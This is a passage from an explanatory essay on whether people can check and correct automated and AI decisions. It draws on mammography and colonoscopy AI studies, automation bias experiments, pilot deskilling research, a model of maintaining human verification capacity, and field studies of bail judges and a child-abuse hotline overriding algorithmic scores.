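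The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study also estimated what a radiologist adds to AI. AuntMinnie describes it as a prospective study that compared different combinations of readers on the same women. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) counted the cancers that each combination would have flagged among 55,581 women. Two radiologists flagged 250, the AI alone 246, and one radiologist plus the AI 261. On that evidence, adding a radiologist to the AI caught 15 more cancers, and replacing a second radiologist with the AI caught 11 more. A panel of people still discussed the flagged scans before recalling anyone, so even the "AI alone" figure includes a human decision.

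Britain is now testing the same substitution on a much larger scale in a trial called EDITH. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme*, describes a comparison of AI as the second reader, AI triage and ordinary double reading. The trial will include 660,000 women and assign whole clinic days to one method or another, according to ISRCTN. The University of Warwick, which runs the trial, says a human expert will read every image and people will settle disagreements. Its *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says the AI will read one group's scans after the expert does and the other group's scans before the expert does.

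EDITH should give a fairly clean comparison of the second human reader with a machine, because two of its groups differ only in this. It will be less informative about the first human reader, who is present in every group. The order of reading in the second-reader group also matters, because the expert can commit to an answer without knowing the AI's. The people who settle disagreements will then decide which of the machine's alarms to believe, much as readers using the old CAD did, but from a shorter list. The main outcomes are detection and recall, and the researchers will follow the women for another four years to find later cancers. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

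Radiologists also read the scans that the AI fails to process. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, a study in Aberdeen known as GEMINI, reports that among 10,889 women, routine screening found 106 cancers and the AI's support helped find 11 more. But a coding error logged mammographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so 4,992 women's images never reached the AI. The AI rejected another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its criteria. Radiologists read all these scans as usual, which together covered more than a third of the women in the study. A programme that had already let most of its radiologists go would have had a backlog of some 6,000 scans and few people to read them.

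### When the AI is wrong

The trials report how well people and AI perform together, averaged over all cases. To find out whether radiologists correct the AI, researchers have to look at the few cases it gets wrong. They have mostly studied these in experiments, where they can choose the AI's mistakes.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion while seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the experts chose the wrong category more than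 half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Those errors would not always have changed the patient's care. On the other hand, radiologists ought to become suspicious of an AI that errs in three cases out of ten, and they may well check one that rarely errs even less carefully.

In a 2026 eye-tracking experiment, radiologists' median sensitivity to cancers that an AI had missed fell from 71% without the AI's output to 39% with it. So they could detect most of these cancers unaided, but overlooked many because the AI hadn't flagged them.

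This is a particular problem for double reading. Suppose that each of two radiologists finds 71% of the cancers that the AI misses, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will overlook the same cancer about 8% of the time. If each finds only 39% after seeing the AI's wrong answer, both will overlook it 37% of the time. Real readers tend to miss cancers on the same difficult scans, so both figures are too low, but the comparison shows how much of the second reader's value can be lost. Keach and Robbins, the almanac computers, undermined their comparer's check in much the same way by copying from each other.

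How can this be true if AI-supported screening finds more cancers? The AI misses few cancers, and its help with the others outweighs the harm. Let a be the share of cancers that the AI flags, g the rise in the radiologist's sensitivity to those, and l the fall in sensitivity to the ones it misses. The overall change in sensitivity is

a·g − (1 − a)·l

In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, an AI flags 90, and a radiologist finds 80% of those unaided and 90% with the AI's help. At the rates from the eye-tracking experiment, the radiologist also finds about 7 of the 10 cancers the AI misses when unaided, but only about 4 when using the AI. The total rises from 79 (72 plus 7) to 85 (81 plus 4), so overall sensitivity improves by six points even though the number of AI misses the radiologist catches falls by nearly half. Because detection of the missed cancers drops by 32 points, the radiologist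 must gain more than 3.6 points on the flagged cancers for overall sensitivity to rise. If the AI flagged only 70 of the 100, the gain would have to be almost 14 points. Better AI therefore makes it easier for good average results to hide poor correction of the AI's misses.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reader experiment in which AI raised average sensitivity by three percentage points, to 86%, and specificity by two, to 79%, without slowing the readers down. Those averages don't show how the readers did on the cancers that the AI missed. MASAI's overall sensitivity doesn't show this either, although its radiologists may have been more alert than volunteers in an experiment because they had real patients.

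Radiologists will not easily notice from their own work that an AI is missing cancers. The readers in the 2008 British trial each read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. At five cancers per 1,000 women, someone with that workload sees about 25 cancers a year, and an AI that flags 90% of them will miss two or three. Some of those will be diagnosed as interval cancers a year or two later, perhaps at another hospital. Meanwhile, the radiologist will have seen the AI read thousands of scans correctly.

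Changes to the display may help. In another 2026 experiment, radiologists saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the AI's score. The heatmaps reduced the effect of the AI's errors but did not remove it. With a heatmap, an expert can see, for instance, that the AI has reacted to a harmless fold of skin. It is less obvious how a heatmap would help with a tumour that the AI has missed, since a blank area could reassure the radiologist as easily as a low score does. Requiring radiologists to record an answer before they see the AI's is the more direct remedy, and it needs no new software. But CAD's history suggests that a rule about reading order has little effect unless the system enforces it.

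### Radiologists who questioned the machine, and radiologists who did not

People can fail to check a machine properly in ways other than following it too readily. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists at a large American hospital where three departments used AI tools for breast cancer, lung cancer and estimating a child's age from the bones. In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion, and the tools gave no reasons. This made the radiologists less certain, and they had to decide what to do about the disagreement while other patients waited.

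Only the lung specialists consistently used the AI's results in their final judgments. When the AI's result differed from their own, they went back to the images to find out what the tool might have responded to and whether it could be right. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI. The radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and generally stayed with their own opinion. In all three departments, the AI formally assisted an expert who made the decision, but in those two, switching it off would have had little effect on the diagnoses.

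In those two departments, the machine's contribution had become nominal. A radiologist who ignores the AI cannot be misled into the kind of errors seen in Dratsch's experiment, but also misses the cancers that only the AI would have caught. An experiment on how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own evidence likewise found that they gave the predictions too little weight. Whether people trust a tool too much or too little probably depends on how it presents its results, how often they have seen it make mistakes, and whether they have already formed a view. A radiologist who has just judged a breast normal has good reason to dismiss two CAD marks that appear afterward, because such marks are nearly always false. One who sees a confident score first has no earlier judgment to weigh against it.

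Lebovitz and colleagues did not check the diagnoses against what patients turned out to have, so their study does not show whether the lung specialists corrected more errors than the other radiologists. It seems likely, because a disagreement between two imperfect readers is a good sign that one of them has made a mistake, and the lung specialists were the ones who tried to find out which. This took extra time. A hospital that buys AI to shorten its reading lists would have to leave that time in the schedule, and radiologists can only use it if they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

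## Why do people lose the ability to check automated work?

Radiologists misled by an AI could often have found the missed cancers unaided, so they had not forgotten how to read a scan. People can also miss a machine's errors without being misled. Their attention may have drifted, they may have lost track of what the system was doing, or they may no longer know how to do the task. These problems need different remedies. Rest restores attention but not a forgotten skill, and an alert, skilled person who arrives during an emergency still needs time to find out what is happening.

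The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), traced these problems to how engineers automate industrial plants. Designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as possible. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks and also makes taking over harder. A plant is probably behaving strangely when an operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had little chance to practise.

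### Watching for something that rarely happens

People get worse at watching the longer they do it, which psychologists call *vigilance decline*. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report the occasional double step. Citing his work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A person therefore cannot do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, and an automatic alarm has to do it.

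People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of overlapping everyday objects and asked whether each picture contained a tool. When half the pictures did, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed about 30% and tended to give up on each picture sooner. Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, but the result matters for net correction because h, the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer fixes, may fall when the machine makes fewer errors, even if those errors are no harder to spot.

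The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm failed. Operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often would give operators more errors to find, but they would stop trusting it. Managers can instead plant known errors among the real cases, which also lets them measure how many the reviewers catch.

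Frequent alarms may also wear people out. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital by their order in the doctor's working day. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of the first three examinations of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Ordinary tiredness should have lowered both rates, so fatigue with the AI's alerts is a reasonable explanation, though the study did not measure fatigue directly.

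### Taking over without knowing what has happened

An attentive person may still not know enough to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines *situation awareness* as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind conclusions and predictions about the plant more than raw readings. Someone who has only been monitoring an automated plant has formed few of these, so in a sudden emergency they have to act on very little information.

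Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank springs a leak and the control system opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The level gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be serious. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual adjustments like this and to make their own failures obvious. She also pointed out that if operators are to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

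The right way to hand over control depends on how much time there is. The system can shut down automatically if doing so is cheap and simple. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. When failures develop somewhat faster, operators can gain time by using responses they have rehearsed until they need no thought. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The Uber driver in Arizona faced this last kind of failure, and the warning came too late to act on.

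### Pilots who no longer fly by hand

Skill fades over months and years. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Such a person also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people recall it easily only if they use it often, and classroom teaching is no substitute for practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

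Different skills fade at different rates. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots today fly often but leave much of the work to computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. Only two ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, but the group's handling of the aircraft was mostly sound.

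The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify the fault. The pilots detected the faults but often failed to diagnose them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only 11 compared that altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots slowed down until they set off the stall warning, and eight of them did so at least four times.

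The experimenters asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who do not follow what the automation is doing lose the ability to do its work themselves. But a pilot who is easily distracted might perform poorly even with no loss of skill. The study had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it shows their weaknesses but does not prove that automation caused them.

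### Endoscopists who got used to AI

The most direct test of whether AI weakens unaided checking comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off automatically according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

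Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the published objections. One is that the later group of patients was slightly younger than the earlier group and included more men (45% against 38%). Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so these differences have opposite effects, and adjusting for them hardly changed the result. A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study period, counting those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may simply have been in more of a hurry, and nobody recorded how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

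Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI, but so could a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the AI's help.

Only 19 endoscopists took part, all experienced, and some did very few examinations. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

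Critics also point to the study's secondary outcomes. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker than the others. The drop in adenomas per examination is about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the main result, in a measure that varies more from patient to patient. Doctors who had become a little less careful would probably start missing small growths before large ones.

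Even if the decline was real, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average and were still doing examinations without AI, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to find adenomas within three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the remedy is to restore their attention rather than retrain them.

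Later studies have not reproduced the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference well within chance. Three improved and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors' detection rate rose while they used AI, but there was no lasting change after adjustment for differences between patients.

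Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen's team suggests that any deskilling may be temporary. Their measure would also have missed a decline limited to very small growths. But a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), looked at unaided examinations while AI was in use for others, as the Polish study did. Among its 53 endoscopists, those who started with high detection rates kept improving without AI, and the rest showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over the three years could have masked some loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later performance among trainees who learned with AI, although they studied only six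 doctors. These results make a short-term dip plausible but do not prove that AI causes lasting skill loss in colonoscopy.

Evidence from older tools also suggests that help doesn't always weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. The effect may depend largely on how much practice people still get, which organisations can partly control.

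### Why a better check can leave weaker checkers

An organisation that keeps only as much human skill as it can justify may keep less when its automated check improves. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) mathematically model how much *verification capacity* an organisation keeps, meaning people's ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated check. The model covers only failures of the check that the organisation recognises, and errors that nobody has timed or designed to get past the check.

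In the model, evidence from different sources adds up. Let B be the evidence available to people without special training, K the amount that human skill adds, and G the amount that the automated check adds. In the units of the paper's numerical example, the share of errors detected is

Φ(√(B + K + G) − z)

z is the threshold for raising an alarm, which is 1.645 if the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound cases. Φ converts the result into a probability, the share of a bell curve that lies below it. In the example, B is 0.25. With a very good check (G = 16) and little skill (K = 0.48), the square root is about 4.09 and detection is 99.3%. When the check fails, G drops to zero, the square root to 0.85 and detection to 21.5%.

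The organisation chooses how much skill to maintain. Skill in the next period is

qK + u

where q is the share that survives and u is what new practice and training add. In the example, 15% of skill fades each period. Practice costs money because people doing work by hand are slower than the machine.

While a very good check is working, extra skill barely improves detection. Starting from K = 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection by about 0.2 percentage points. The same unit would add about 10 points with a much weaker check (G = 2.25) and about 16 if the check has failed. An organisation with a good check therefore gains little from extra skill most of the time, and cuts back on skill. The table shows where three organisations end up after their checks have worked for a long time.

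| Automated check | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (G = 2.25) | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle (G = 6.25) | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best (G = 16) | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Each organisation foresees that skill will fade and bears all the losses from the errors it misses, so carelessness does not explain these results. The organisation with the best check misses fewer errors in the long run than the one with the weakest (8.8% against 15.0%), but far more when the check fails (41.3% against 23.0%). Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any workplace. They assume the check is out of action a fifth of the time, in long spells. If failures were rarer, the organisation would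 have even less reason to maintain skill.

The result assumes that human skill contributes evidence of its own even while the check works, and that this evidence is independent of the machine's. If people and the machine make the same mistakes, adding their evidence together overstates what they can detect. The main example also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the check is working. A software change that both disabled the check and introduced bugs would break this assumption, and an organisation that had relied on it when planning would have too little human skill.

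In some conditions, skill and checking are complements, meaning that a better check makes skill more valuable. Write d for the square root in the formula. A better check lowers the return on skill as long as

d² − z·d + 1 > 0

This holds for every d if z is below 2, which means accepting false alarms on more than 2.28% of sound cases. Under a stricter limit of 1%, z is 2.326 and the inequality fails when d lies between about 0.57 and 1.76. In that range, people and machine together detect only about 4 to 28% of errors. Most errors fall well below the threshold for raising an alarm, and a better check brings more of them close enough that a little extra skill would detect them. This happens only when the check is poor. Once the check can find half of the errors without skilled help, improving it further reduces the incentive to train. Outside the model, a tool may also make expertise more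 valuable by giving experts something to interpret, as happened when the lung specialists re-examined their scans after the AI disagreed with them.

An organisation might plan to retrain people once the check fails, but training takes time to work. Suppose that it needs one unit of skill, that 10% fades each period, and that new training first takes effect four periods after the failure. If it starts with exactly one unit, it will have 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and will fall short before the training helps. To stay at or above one unit, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if the requirement is K* and training takes L periods to count, the starting stock must be at least

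K*/q^(L−1)

Training already under way reduces this amount, and so does manual work during the failure if it keeps people in practice.

The organisation could also prepare by postponing decisions, keeping a second automated check, or accepting more false alarms during a failure. Allowing false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5% would raise the best-equipped organisation's initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%. A regulator could also require every organisation to be able to detect at least half of the errors without its check. In the example, this would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best check and add no costs for those with weaker checks.

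### Rules that make people practise

Gan and Gan describe the minimum practice requirements that already exist in nuclear power and aviation. To keep an active licence in the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. To fly, an American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

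The landing rule for pilots covers only some of the skills they need. Casner's pilots were weakest at navigating without the computer and diagnosing faults, and a pilot can make three good landings without doing either. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. The reactor rules come closer to protecting operators' ability to check automated work, because they require performance tests as well as hours on the job. However, completing the hours does not show that an operator can still recognise a rare fault.

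Studies of pilots suggest that recent practice helps. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. This correlation may partly reflect more capable pilots choosing to fly by hand more often. In medicine, a review found that deliberate practice on simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, so people may not need to practise on live cases.

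What people practise matters as well as how often. Pilots in Casner's study who said their airline training included puzzling instrument readings handled the simulated failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. Bainbridge had recommended training people in general strategies, using unlikely events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She expected this to be expensive, and thought the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators would rarely have to step in.

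## When can a person improve on a machine that is usually right?

Even an alert, well-trained reviewer may be less accurate than the machine. Suppose that a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 95% of cases, and a person who judges separately is right in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1,000 cases divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 760 | 190 |
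| Machine wrong | 40 | 10 |

The person and the machine disagree in 230 of the 1,000 cases, and the machine is right in about 83% of those. If the organisation always uses the person's answer, it fixes 40 errors and creates 190. But the disagreements contain 40 of the machine's 50 errors. The machine is wrong in 17% of the cases where the two disagree and in only 1.3% of those where they agree, so an organisation that can investigate only some cases thoroughly should choose the disagreements. If the investigation gives the right answer 98% of the time, checking all 230 disagreements reduces the number of errors by about 35, compared with about 7 for checking 230 cases picked at random.

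A quick second opinion would not be enough. Before anyone else looks at a case, the odds are 19 to 1 that the machine is right, which is also the break-even ratio in the net correction formula. A person with 80% accuracy is four times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one, far short of 19. If two such people judge independently and both disagree with the machine, the ratio rises to 16, still just short. With three people, the ratio is 64. Overriding the machine only when all three disagree with it would fix about 26 errors and spoil about 8 correct answers.

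All this depends on the person judging independently. The next table shows what happens otherwise, for a person whose unaided accuracy is always 80%.

| What the person does | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Machine errors among them (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 230 | 40 |
| Sees the machine's answer first and adopts it in a random half of the cases where they would have disagreed | 115 | 20 |
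| Judges separately but makes half of the machine's mistakes too | 200 | 25 |
| Judges separately but makes all of the machine's mistakes too | 150 | 0 |

In the last row, every disagreement comes from a mistake by the person, however carefully they work. The person who adopts the machine's answer half the time and has the final say is right in 87.5% of cases, which is better than the 80% they would manage alone but worse than the machine's 95%.

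### Experiments on people and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

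Combining people with AI beat either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One research team tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People identifying birds in pictures were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

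Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that in more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone weaker than the AI then has to accept its answer in most disagreements just to match it, whereas someone stronger can gain from occasional good advice. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

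Margondai and colleagues point out that most of these systems were simple classifiers that predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss or gain. A later synthesis suggests that this was not an early sign of newer AI combining better with people. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

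The agents may have misread some papers, since the human audits covered only 30 at each stage. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those now in use. But stronger models would make it harder for a person to add anything, unless people also get better at using them. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

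In a 2024 trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These averages give little reason to expect a person to improve on a stronger machine. However, participants mostly saw the AI's answer before giving their own, which removes much of the value of disagreement. They were also often volunteers with little at stake and no information that the AI lacked. Professionals at work may have more to contribute.

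### Bail judges

A field study of overrides covers 37,855 bail cases in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention before trial. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

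A judge might override the algorithm out of a general preference for releasing more people, without disagreeing about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in preferred release rate would match its performance on this test.

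A defendant in jail cannot miss court, so nobody knows how some of that 80% would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges on the same shifts saw similar defendants. For each risk level, the study plotted the misconduct rate against the release rate across judges, then extended the trend to estimate the misconduct rate for a judge who released everyone. The estimates depend on that extension being accurate, but several ways of doing it gave similar results.

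At equal release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose their overrides. The 10% who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode it about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

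The better judges apparently differed from the worse ones in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from only the facts that the original algorithm used. The better judges outperformed these predictions, so whatever else they considered must have helped, while the worse judges did less well than the predictions, so what they added made their decisions worse.

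Both groups received the same kind of report, which could mention things such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

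The judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. More of them might have beaten the algorithm if they had had more time and a real conversation with the defendant, but this cannot be tested with the study's data.

### Hotline staff with a faulty score

Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could draw on their conversations with callers when deciding which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a tool also showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on government records. A fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool sometimes scored a family as if part of its history did not exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared cases in which staff had seen similar scores.

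When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, staff sent almost 60% of cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of other cases in that range. The investigations largely supported the staff's decisions. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, and to 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

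Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The tool flagged cases with the highest scores, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop them. Staff sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. In a 2022 follow-up, which adjusted for the type of allegation and for differences between staff members, De-Arteaga and colleagues again found that staff compensated for low scores but showed a slight automation bias when flags were mistaken. The fault did not affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed in other ways that staff noticed.

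Hotline staff could overrule a wrong score without realising that the tool was broken. They could hear the caller and look up the family's correct records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The study does not show that staff were better than a working tool, because it mainly compares their decisions with the scores it would have given.

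### Radiologists looking at the same X-ray

Radiologists and diagnostic AI often look at the same image, whereas the hotline staff and their tool had different evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history included the referring doctor's reasons for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

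The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, whereas seeing the patient's history did. Predictions that were close to certain helped the radiologists, but less certain ones worsened their performance.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, likewise found that people held on to their first assessment although the AI was often more accurate. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, when both came partly from the same image. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are even, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies them by four, which makes the probability 80%. A radiologist who sees the shadow and then counts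 the AI's reaction to it as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 94%.

Double counting is the more damaging error. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, people who only underweight the AI still benefit from it, but people who ignore the overlap can do worse than they would without it. Given how the radiologists behaved, the best policy was to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who had seen the AI's answer. The mammography trials in which AI support raised detection show that this does not hold for every system, but in those trials the AI also decided how many people read each scan.

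*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out how the best arrangement depends on overlap, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. It assumes that people count this shared information twice.

| Overlap | Weak machine | Better machine | Very strong machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Show the person its answer | Show the person its answer | Let it decide alone |
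| Medium | Withhold its answer | Show the person its answer | Let it decide alone |
| High | Withhold its answer | Withhold its answer, until the machine is the better of the two | Let it decide alone |

In this model, the machine alone eventually becomes more accurate than the person and machine together, whatever the overlap between them, unless people get better at using its answers. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) suggests that developers could delay that point by training the AI to supply what the person lacks, which can make the pair more accurate even if the AI by itself is no better.

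Neither model covers the 1,000-case example, where the person never sees the machine's answer and the organisation compares their answers and investigates any disagreements. This avoids double counting, but someone has to read every case and someone else has to settle the disagreements.

### What successful overrides had in common

The hotline staff and the better judges apparently improved on a machine by using information it lacked. The radiologists did better with clinical history, which suggests that they could do the same.

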